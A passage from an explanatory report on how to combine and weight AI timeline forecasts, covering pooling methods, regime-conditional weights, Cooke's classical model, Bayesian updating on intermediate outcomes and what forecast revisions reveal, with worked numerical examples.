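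The post's other objection is that averaging log odds can produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Suppose three experts divide arrival between "before 2030", "2030 to 2040" and "after 2040". Each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging log odds gives each period 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Applying the method to cumulative probabilities makes the total 100%, but the middle period then gets 35% and the outer ones 32.5% each, although the experts as a group treat all three alike. Averaging probabilities gives each period a third.

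Each method also suits a different score. An analyst who picked one of the two sources at random would have an average Brier loss of 0.53 if the milestone arrived and 0.18 if it didn't. Averaging the probabilities gives 32.5%, which lowers both losses by 0.076, the largest reduction that any single forecast can guarantee whether or not the milestone arrives. Averaging the log odds gives 22%, which guarantees the largest reduction under the logarithmic score. That score distinguishes sharply between 1% and 0.01%, so an analyst who cares about the difference has more reason to average log odds.

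Epoch AI used both methods in its review of forecasts from 2022 and earlier. It averaged probabilities across five models because they started from different assumptions, and it treated each model's weight as the chance that its assumptions were right. It averaged log odds across five judgement-based forecasts because those forecasters had already considered the available evidence. When recalculated from the rounded published figures, the models' combined chance of arrival by 2050 is 29% with averaged probabilities and 24% with averaged log odds. Epoch AI's own figure was 27%. For the judgement-based forecasts, which were much closer together, both methods give 57%.

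Another option is to take the median of the sources' probabilities at each date. According to *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, the median is better calibrated than the average when the experts are independent and well calibrated. AI forecasters share too much data to count as independent, but the median still limits the influence of one extreme source.

Howerton and colleagues faced a similar lack of outcomes when combining epidemic projections. They recommend choosing a method according to why the sources disagree. If the sources describe different possible futures, the analyst should average probabilities, which preserves the disagreement. If they are noisy estimates of the same distribution, averaging quantiles removes the noise. A trend extrapolation and an expert panel differ over how AI progress works, which is closer to the case of different possible futures. Averaging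 probabilities is therefore a reasonable default for AI sources, with averaged log odds as a check.

### Conditions between now and arrival

Conditional weights depend on the regime, and for a distant milestone, today's regime is weak evidence about the regime in the years before arrival. In the previous section's example, an analyst who was certain of today's regime had a 64% chance of correctly predicting the regime a year later. Over four years, that chance falls to barely more than 50%, and the chance that today's regime lasts without interruption is about 9%.

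The analyst therefore has to consider each future regime, work out a combined forecast for it, and average the results by how likely the regimes are:

P(date ≤ *t*) = Σ over regimes P(regime) × Σ over sources weight(source, regime) × P(source's date ≤ *t*, given the regime)

A regime in this formula, such as "compute growth continues until the end of 2030", describes the whole period up to *t*. The regimes must not overlap and must cover every possibility, so that their probabilities sum to one.

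The outer sum has to average probabilities because exactly one regime will occur, so the law of total probability applies. The inner sum also averages probabilities here, but an analyst could instead average log odds or take the median within each regime.

Only one of the regimes will happen, so nobody can ever score the forecasts made for the others. Howerton and colleagues point out that even the scenario closest to events won't have occurred exactly as specified.

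### A worked case

Suppose an analyst wants to forecast whether the time horizon will reach one work month, at 50% success, by the end of 2030. The analyst gives a 60% probability to a regime in which compute growth continues and 40% to one in which it slows. The forecasts come from a trend extrapolation, a compute-based model and an expert panel. A model like the one by Whitfill and colleagues could supply the compute-based forecasts, but the figures below don't come from it.

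| | Compute growth continues | Compute growth slows |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the regime | 60% | 40% |
| Trend: forecast (weight) | 85% (0.50) | 60% (0.15) |
| Compute model: forecast (weight) | 80% (0.30) | 25% (0.60) |
| Panel: forecast (weight) | 45% (0.20) | 30% (0.25) |

The calculation has three steps:

1. If growth continues: 0.5 × 85% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.2 × 45% = 75.5%.
2. If growth slows: 0.15 × 60% + 0.6 × 25% + 0.25 × 30% = 31.5%.
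3. Overall: 0.6 × 75.5% + 0.4 × 31.5% = 57.9%.

Equal weights would give 70% if growth continues and 38.3% if it slows, or 57.3% overall. The conditional weights changed the forecast by 5.5 points in one regime and 6.8 in the other, but in opposite directions, so the overall forecast barely changed. Raising the chance of a slowdown from 40% to 60% has a much larger effect, lowering the overall forecast to 49.1%.

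The weights in the slowdown column have to be judgements, because no AI forecasts have resolved during a slowdown. Reassuringly, these weights matter little here, but other choices of weights and methods matter more.

| Choice | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| Conditional weights | 57.9% |
| Equal weights | 57.3% |
| Trend and compute model as one group, panel as another, equal weight per group | 52.8% |
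| Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in both regimes | 62.7% |
| Conditional weights, averaging log odds within each regime | 58.9% |
| Median source in each regime | 60.0% |
| Conditional weights, 60% chance of a slowdown | 49.1% |

Adding 20 percentage points to the chance of a slowdown changes the result more than any other choice does. The method of averaging within a regime makes little difference, because the probabilities aren't extreme.

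### When the weights matter more

Changing the chance of a slowdown changes the overall forecast by that amount times the gap between the forecasts for the two regimes, which is 44 points in the worked case. Shifting weight from one source to another in both regimes changes the overall forecast by the weight shifted times the gap between those sources' overall forecasts. The trend's overall forecast is 75% and the panel's is 39%, a gap of 36 points.

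With equal weights, the gap between the regimes is only 31.7 points, so the choice of weights can matter more than the chance of a slowdown. Moving 0.2 of the weight from the trend to the panel lowers the forecast by 7.2 points, whereas adding 20 points to the chance of a slowdown lowers it by 6.3. The chance of a slowdown matters more here only if the analyst is choosing between fairly similar sets of weights, or between sets whose effects cancel.

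The weights also matter more when a slowdown would do little to delay the milestone. Suppose the three forecasts for a slowdown were 80%, 70% and 40% instead of 60%, 25% and 30%. The conditional weights would then give 70.9% overall, and equal weights would give 67.3%, which is 3.6 points less. Raising the chance of a slowdown to 60% would lower the 70.9% by only 2.3 points.

This may be more realistic, since METR's newest trend would reach a work month in mid-2027, before a slowdown had much time to take effect.

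The timing of a slowdown can matter as much as its probability. A 40% chance of a slowdown by the end of 2030 could mean a chance of about 12% in each of the four years, if one hasn't already started. Suppose a slowdown starting in 2027 would give the 31.5% forecast from the worked case, and later starts would give 45%, 60% and 72%. Treating each starting year as a separate regime gives an overall forecast of 65%, seven points higher than treating every slowdown as an early one. An analyst should split a regime by starting date when its forecasts depend this strongly on when it begins.

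### Double counting

The formula requires a separate forecast for each regime from each source, but most sources publish a single forecast that already allows for several regimes. If the members of the panel in the worked case also put the chance of a slowdown at 40%, the panel would publish 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 30% = 39%.

An analyst who mistook the 39% for a forecast that assumed continued growth might lower it by a third, to 26%, for the slowdown regime. The analyst would then calculate the panel's overall forecast as 0.6 × 39% + 0.4 × 26% = 33.8%, which counts the chance of a slowdown twice because the 39% already accounts for it.

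The best remedy is to ask the source for a forecast under each regime. If that isn't possible, the analyst can estimate the two forecasts from the published one. Let *U* be the published probability, *q* the source's own chance of a slowdown, and *k* the forecast under a slowdown as a fraction of the forecast without one. Then

forecast if growth continues = *U*/(1 − *q* + *qk*)

With *U* = 39%, *q* = 0.4 and *k* = 2/3, this recovers the 45% forecast without a slowdown, and multiplying by *k* gives 30% with one. The probability of a slowdown, *q*, has to be the source's, not the analyst's. If the panelists had thought a slowdown only 20% likely, the same 39% would imply forecasts of about 42% without a slowdown and 28% with one.

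An analyst who can't estimate *q* or *k* for a source can combine the other sources with the formula, then average the result with that source's published forecast. In the worked case, leaving out the panel and rescaling the other weights gives 62.7%. Giving that figure a weight of 0.8 and the panel's 39% a weight of 0.2 produces 57.9%, the same as before. The results agree this closely because the panel's weight is similar in both regimes.

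Some forecasts cover only one regime. The AI Futures Project's recent forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so they can't be used as forecasts for one. If the trend extrapolation in the worked case had no slowdown forecast, rescaling the other two weights so that they sum to 1 would lower the combined forecast for the slowdown regime from 31.5% to 26.5%, and the overall forecast would be 55.9%.

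An analyst can also penalize a source twice for the same fault. In the worked case, a slowdown lowers the trend's forecast from 85% to 60% and its weight from 0.5 to 0.15. If the 60% already corrects for slower compute growth, the analyst needs some other reason to think the corrected forecast is worse than its rivals before cutting its weight.

### Presenting the result

The overall probability should always appear with the conditional ones. Two analysts who both report 57% may disagree about what a slowdown would do, and a reader with a different forecast for compute needs the conditional probabilities to recalculate the overall one.

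| | If compute growth continues | If it slows | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the regime | 60% | 40% | |
| Trend | 85% | 60% | 75% |
| Compute model | 80% | 25% | 58% |
| Panel | 45% | 30% | 39% |
| Equal weights | 70% | 38% | 57% |
| Conditional weights | 76% | 32% | 58% |

If the equal-weight forecast is the main one, a short summary could say that there is about a 57% chance of a one-month time horizon by the end of 2030, or 70% if compute growth continues and 38% if it slows. It should add that the analyst puts the chance of a slowdown at 40%, that raising this to 60% would lower the overall forecast to 51%, and that forecasts from the individual sources range from 39% to 75%. The percentages should be whole numbers because none of the inputs are precise enough to justify decimals.

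To produce a combined date, the analyst repeats the calculation for every year and finds where the overall probability passes 50%. Suppose the conditional weights give these results:

| By the end of | If growth continues | If it slows | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| 2029 | 62% | 26% | 48% |
| 2030 | 76% | 32% | 58% |

Interpolating between the last two rows gives an overall median of March 2030. Averaging the medians of the two regimes would give the wrong answer. If the median is April 2029 with continued growth and the end of 2034 with a slowdown, the weighted average of the two is July 2031, which is sixteen months too late.

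The median can also hide the shape of the forecast. When the regimes imply very different dates, the combined curve can have two peaks, with the median between them in years that aren't especially likely under either regime. The analyst should therefore report the median for each regime as well as the overall median, and the years by which the overall probability reaches 10% and 90%. If the overall probability never reaches 90%, the report should give the chance that the milestone doesn't arrive by the last year covered.

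## Weighting long-range forecasts that have not resolved

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2045. As Sarma and colleagues point out, experts have no track record on AGI, so the weights used to combine their forecasts must rest on indirect evidence. An analyst can look at how accurate each source has been on shorter-term questions, ask knowledgeable people which sources they trust, update the weights as events unfold, or study how each source's forecasts have changed.

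### Short-run accuracy

Until long-range forecasts resolve, the obvious way to weight them is by each forecaster's accuracy on questions that have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the correlations between XPT participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

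The correlations show whether accurate short-run forecasters lean towards high or low risk, but they don't test whether those forecasters' long-range forecasts will turn out to be right. Suppose the true answer lies in the middle of the range, the best short-run forecasters cluster around it, and the worst scatter widely on both sides. The correlation would be zero even though short-run accuracy was an excellent guide. The forecasters were also estimating the risk of catastrophe by 2100 rather than when AGI will arrive, and someone who expects AGI in 2030 may think it will be safe.

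The result does have one practical consequence. If source *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and estimate *x*ᵢ, then

weighted average − simple average = Cov(*w*, *x*) / average *w*

Weighting forecasters in proportion to their accuracy barely changes their average estimate when accuracy and the estimates are uncorrelated. The XPT participants' accuracy was uncorrelated with their risk estimates, so this weighting would have barely changed their average.

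The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025 bears more directly on timelines, and there too respondents' accuracy on benchmarks had no clear relation to when they expected human-level machines. Epoch AI explains that the two might not be linked because people can have long timelines for different reasons. Some expect slow progress on benchmarks, while others think benchmarks reveal little about progress towards human-level machines. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal, so scoring their benchmark forecasts would do little to settle which of them is right about AGI.

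Forecasters chosen for their short-run skill also disagree about AGI. 80,000 Hours reports that the XPT's superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048, while Samotsvety, a team with an outstanding record, gave about 28% by 2030. Samotsvety made its forecast a year later, after the release of ChatGPT, and its members had engaged more deeply with AI. Both groups built their records mostly by forecasting current events, and 80,000 Hours warns that this skill may not extend to distant and radically new ones.

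### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgement, developed a more formal way to use short-run accuracy. His classical model weights experts by how they perform on calibration questions, which are questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The experts also answer the questions the analyst cares about, which nobody can check.

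For each question, an expert usually gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. The analyst then scores the expert on two qualities:

1. Statistical accuracy is the *p*-value of a test of whether the expert's percentiles are right. About 5% of outcomes should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the 95th percentile.
2. Information measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a broad background distribution. Narrower intervals score higher.

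The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight. In the usual form of the test, *s*ⱼ is the share of outcomes that fell in range *j*, *p*ⱼ is the expected share and *N* is the number of questions. The statistic

2*N* Σ *s*ⱼ ln(*s*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ)

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom if the expert is accurate.

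The table works through an invented example with ten questions.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes in the four ranges, lowest to highest | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Product | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Weight | 0.80 | 0.20 |

B's distributions are twice as informative as A's, but A still gets four times B's weight. Statistical accuracy often varies by several orders of magnitude within a panel, so it usually affects the weights much more than informativeness does. With a cut-off above 0.10, B would get no weight.

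*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) tested the method on 33 professional studies, most with about ten calibration questions. On the questions used to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 studies. For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the questions and scored the combinations on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 studies, a result with a probability of about 0.001 if the methods were equally good.

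*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of them. They won because they produced narrower distributions. Their average statistical accuracy was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights, so an analyst who worries mainly about overconfidence has less reason to switch to them.

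Performance weighting also improved point forecasts only modestly. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median cut the typical error by about 32% compared with averaging their medians. Using performance weights instead cut it by about 39% from the same baseline. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for full distributions and averaging those rather than their medians.

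Earlier tests gave mixed results. Robert Clemen, who first asked whether the method worked on new questions, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, Lin and Cheng (2009) left out one question at a time and predicted it from the rest. They found no significant difference between the two weightings across 40 studies, although their earlier analysis of 28 studies had favoured performance weights.

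Colson and Cooke argue that testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time is unfair to them. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives 20%, and the coin lands equally often on each side. If experts are weighted by the probability they gave to the results, these two get equal weight. Removing one tail makes the remaining results four times as likely under the first expert's forecast as under the second's, so the combined chance of heads rises to 68% and the removed tail gets only 32%. Each omission shifts weight towards whoever did badly on the omitted question. This is a real flaw in the test, though Cooke is defending his own method, and his preferred tests judge it by the same combined score that sets the weights.

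Performance weights can also be unstable. Cooke and colleagues tested this in a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, trying all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the questions to set the weights. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which questions were used. The researchers conclude that their tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

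They also tested whether differences between experts were noise by randomly reassigning answers among the members of each panel. If the differences were noise, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should have exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Experts therefore differ in skill, at least across the calibration questions in a single study. It is harder to know whether the differences extend to the questions of interest, because those questions rarely resolve.

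For AI, the calibration questions could concern next year's benchmark scores, company revenue and computing power. The test assumes that the questions are independent, which AI questions often aren't. If one unexpectedly strong model pushed four of ten outcomes above a source's 95th percentile and the rest fell evenly in the two middle ranges, the source's statistical accuracy would drop to 0.008, so one surprise would nearly eliminate the source. An analyst should use questions whose outcomes depend on many different releases, or use the classical model only as a check.

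### Weights set by judgement

An analyst can also ask people which forecasts they trust. For its review of long-range AI forecasts, Epoch AI asked eight of its staff how likely each of five models was to have essentially right assumptions, and how likely the forecaster behind each of five judgement-based forecasts was to be well calibrated. Epoch AI rescaled each person's answers to sum to 1, then averaged them across the eight staff.

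| Model | Chance by 2050 | Average weight | Range of individual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 47% | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 |
| Semi-informative priors, based on how long AI research has gone without success | 11% | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 |
| Phase transitions, based on past changes in economic growth | 8% | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 |
| Insights-based model, which counts discoveries still needed | 8% | 0.03 | 0–0.15 |
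| Whole brain emulation, or simulating a human brain | 25% | 0.03 | 0–0.07 |

The weighted average of the models gave a 27% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2050, with a median of 2089. The result depended heavily on who set the weights. With each person's own weights, the 2050 figure ranges from 16% to 41%.

Among the judgement-based forecasts, Samotsvety got the largest average weight, 0.40, followed by Metaculus with 0.23, Cotra's personal forecast with 0.17, Karnofsky's with 0.12 and the 2022 AI Impacts survey with 0.08. The combined chance by 2050 was 57%, with a median of 2045. Averaging the probabilities with each person's weights gives between 54% and 59%, a narrow range because the five forecasts were already close together.

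Epoch AI warned that the forecasts used different definitions and that the model results were even more sensitive to how they were combined than to the weights. When Epoch AI posted the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked how independent the forecasts were, since the Metaculus forecasters had probably seen the models. Cotra also appears twice, once through her model and once through a personal forecast derived from it, and staff who favoured the model tended to favour her forecast too.

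Another reader objected to averaging models that describe different routes to AI. If brain emulation had a 25% chance of succeeding by 2050 and machine learning independently had 47%, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.75 × 0.53 = 60%. A simple average gives 36%. One of the review's contributors replied that several other models already implicitly allowed for brain emulation, in which case adding it separately would count it twice.

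A third reader noted that the two medians were 44 years apart and asked how much weight each group should get. The review didn't set these weights. Weighting the groups equally would put the chance by 2050 at about 42%, but that choice would matter more than any of the weights within the groups.

Rescaling the weights also hides doubt about all the models together. Someone who gives each of five models a 5% chance of being right ends up with the same weights, 0.2 each, as someone who gives each a 20% chance. If only one model can be right, the first person thinks there is a 75% chance that none is, but the combined forecast omits this doubt. An analyst can fix this by adding a "none of these" option with its own wide distribution.

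Weights set by judgement can account for things that no score measures, such as a known flaw in a model. But people who already expect early AGI may give more weight to forecasts that predict it. Asking people to set the weights before they see the forecast dates would reduce this problem, though well-informed staff will already know many of the dates.

### Updating on intermediate outcomes

Events before AGI can change the sources' weights if the sources gave those events different probabilities. Bayes' rule multiplies each source's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. In an invented example, sources A and B start with equal weights, and A gave the observed result a 35% probability while B gave it 10%. A's new weight is 0.35/(0.35 + 0.10) = 78%, and B's is 22%.

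That update assumes that the source which was right about the intermediate result is correspondingly more likely to be right about AGI. An analyst who doubts this can discount the evidence by raising each probability to a power λ between 0 and 1:

new weight ∝ old weight × *p*^λ

λ sets how much the evidence counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (in full). Setting λ = ½ halves the log of the likelihood ratio, which reduces the ratio from 3.5 to √3.5 ≈ 1.87 and gives weights of 65% and 35%.

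In the XPT, multiplying each group's probabilities for the four AI outcomes gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favor of the experts over the superforecasters. If the two groups started with equal weights, this would raise the experts' weight to 98%, but it assumes the outcomes are independent. Treating them as one event and using the geometric mean gives a ratio of 2.8 and a weight of 74%. Halving the log of that ratio, in case skill doesn't carry over, lowers the weight to 63%. Dropping the Olympiad question, which could resolve this early only because progress was fast, lowers it further to 62%.

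The first adjustment deals with outcomes that share a cause, and the analyst can make it by grouping questions. The second needs evidence about how skill changes with lead time. Ideally, many forecasters would have records at both one year and ten years, and the analyst would choose the λ for which weights based on the one-year records best predicted ten-year accuracy. No published study appears to have estimated λ for AI forecasts, so the value of one half is a judgement.

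Without such records, the analyst has to set the discount by reasoning about how the resolved forecasts relate to the long-range ones. For a compute-based model, accuracy in forecasting computing power deserves a mild discount, because the model derives its date from the same projection. Accuracy in forecasting benchmark scores deserves a heavy discount if the sources disagree mainly about what benchmarks mean. Cooke and colleagues give a more general reason for a discount. They warn that the results may not extend to the questions of interest if experts' scores reflect conditions specific to the calibration questions.

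Another way to express the doubt is to suppose that skill carries over with probability one half and is otherwise irrelevant. The weight on A is then the average of 78% and 50%, or 64%, almost the same as before. The methods differ more when the evidence is extreme. If B had given the result a probability of only 0.1%, λ = ½ would put 95% of the weight on A, while averaging would put only 75%. Averaging is safer when one bad miss might be weak evidence about the quality of a source's view of AGI.

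Intermediate questions vary greatly in how much their answers can change the weights given to rival forecasters. One question in the XPT was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If the two groups start with equal weights, the experts' weight would rise to 90% after a yes and fall to 48% after a no. The outcome that both groups expect would therefore leave the weights almost unchanged.

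In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to work together to find the questions resolving by 2030 whose answers they expected to change their beliefs most. The participants included a concerned group, who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group, who put it at 0.12%. An analyst could do the same with timeline forecasters, recording each source's probabilities before the outcomes are known.

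Intermediate outcomes can also change a source's forecast date instead of its weight, as happened when the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*. If a miss revealed a fault in the source's method, the analyst may still lower its weight, even if the source has already revised its date.

### What revisions reveal

Long-range forecasters leave a record even before their questions resolve, because they revise their forecasts. A well-reasoned probability should equal the forecaster's own expectation of what it will be later:

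*p*ₜ = E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | *F*ₜ]

Someone who expects to raise a probability next year already has a reason to raise it today. Revisions should therefore be unpredictable. Repeated shifts in one direction suggest that the forecaster reacts too slowly to news, though a run of real surprises can produce the same pattern. If revisions were equally likely to go up or down, four in a row would go the same way one time in eight.

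The rule applies to probabilities for a fixed date, such as the chance of AGI by 2040, and only approximately to median dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a constant 5% chance of arriving each year. The median is always about 13.5 years away, so it moves a year later with every year that passes without AGI, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. The chance of AGI by 2040 also falls in each of those years, but it would jump to 100% if AGI arrived, so its expected change is zero.

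The dates forecast in the AI Impacts surveys have moved in one direction. Almost all the questions in the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeat those from 2016 and 2022, so the dates are reasonably comparable. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the results of a fourth round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

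| Survey | 50% date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply | Change | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2 years earlier | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 12 years earlier | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 5 years earlier | 18 |

Three revisions in the same direction are weak evidence of error, since chance alone would produce them a quarter of the time. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT's release surprised nearly everyone. The surveys also didn't follow the same people. The latest drew 1,580 usable responses from researchers who had published at six leading venues, and AI Impacts thinks it probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less.

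The surveys' questions about nearer milestones give stronger evidence that the researchers react slowly. 80,000 Hours notes that in 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. In 2023 they moved this to 2025, although AI could arguably do it already. Because this revision was too small, they might also have moved the AGI date too little, but it doesn't show by how much.

Survey dates have not simply moved earlier over time. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of experts from 2012 and 2013, whose median estimate was an even chance around 2040–2050. That is earlier than the AI Impacts date from 2016 and close to the dates from the latest surveys. The samples and definitions differ, so this isn't a true reversal.

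Correcting the survey by extending its trend would be a mistake, because the result would depend largely on the period chosen. If the forecast date kept moving earlier at its average pace from 2016 to 2024, it would coincide with the actual date in about 2030. At the pace from 2016 to 2022, it would do so in about 2038.

Metaculus's median forecast for AGI has moved both earlier and later. According to 80,000 Hours, the median was 50 years away in 2020, or about 2070. Epoch AI recorded a median of 2039 in October 2022. By early 2025 it had fallen to about 2031, but over the following year it rose by two years. The constant-chance forecaster's median would have risen by one year over the same period because AGI hadn't arrived, so disappointing news need explain only part of the rise. The crowd also grew, from 314 forecasters in October 2022 to nearly 2,000.

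The forecast's movement in both directions counts against the idea that Metaculus always reacts too slowly, but the forecast could still be inaccurate because forecasters can also overreact. If a probability starts at *p* and eventually reaches 0 or 1, the squares of all its changes should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. For a forecast that starts at 30%, that is 0.21. One that went from 30% to 60%, back to 30% and up to 60% again would already have a total of 0.27. One forecast could exceed the expected total by chance, but the same pattern across many questions would suggest overreaction.

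A forecast that never changes isn't necessarily better. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in the XPT barely changed each other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Each side may already have considered the other's evidence, or both may have been stubborn. Revisions are therefore most useful for deciding which sources to question, and a handful of them isn't enough to justify a numerical weight.

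### Keeping equal weights

Using equal weights avoids these doubtful steps and usually sacrifices little accuracy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 and B gives 25%. Equal weights give 42.5%. The discounted weights of 65% and 35% give about 48%, and the fully updated weights of 78% and 22% give about 52%. If the discounted weights produced exactly the right probability, using equal weights instead would add only 0.003 to the expected Brier loss. If equal weights produced the right probability, using the fully updated weights would add 0.009.

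The substitutes also share a bias, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Short-run scores, performance weights and intermediate outcomes from the recent years of fast progress all tend to favour sources that expected fast progress. Judgemental weights may lean the same way, because the people who set them have watched the same events.

The best default is therefore to group sources that share inputs, weight the groups equally, and show the discounted update as a sensitivity check. In the example, the analyst would report a 43% chance by 2040, a range of 25% to 60% across the sources, and a range of 43% to 52% across the weightings. The range across the sources is much wider, so the disagreement between them matters more than the choice of weights.

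Reporting the spread is even more important for dates. Epoch AI's two medians are 2045 for the judgement-based forecasts and 2089 for the models. Their midpoint is 2067, which is neither group's central estimate. Someone planning for AGI would do better to know both medians and test the plan against each.
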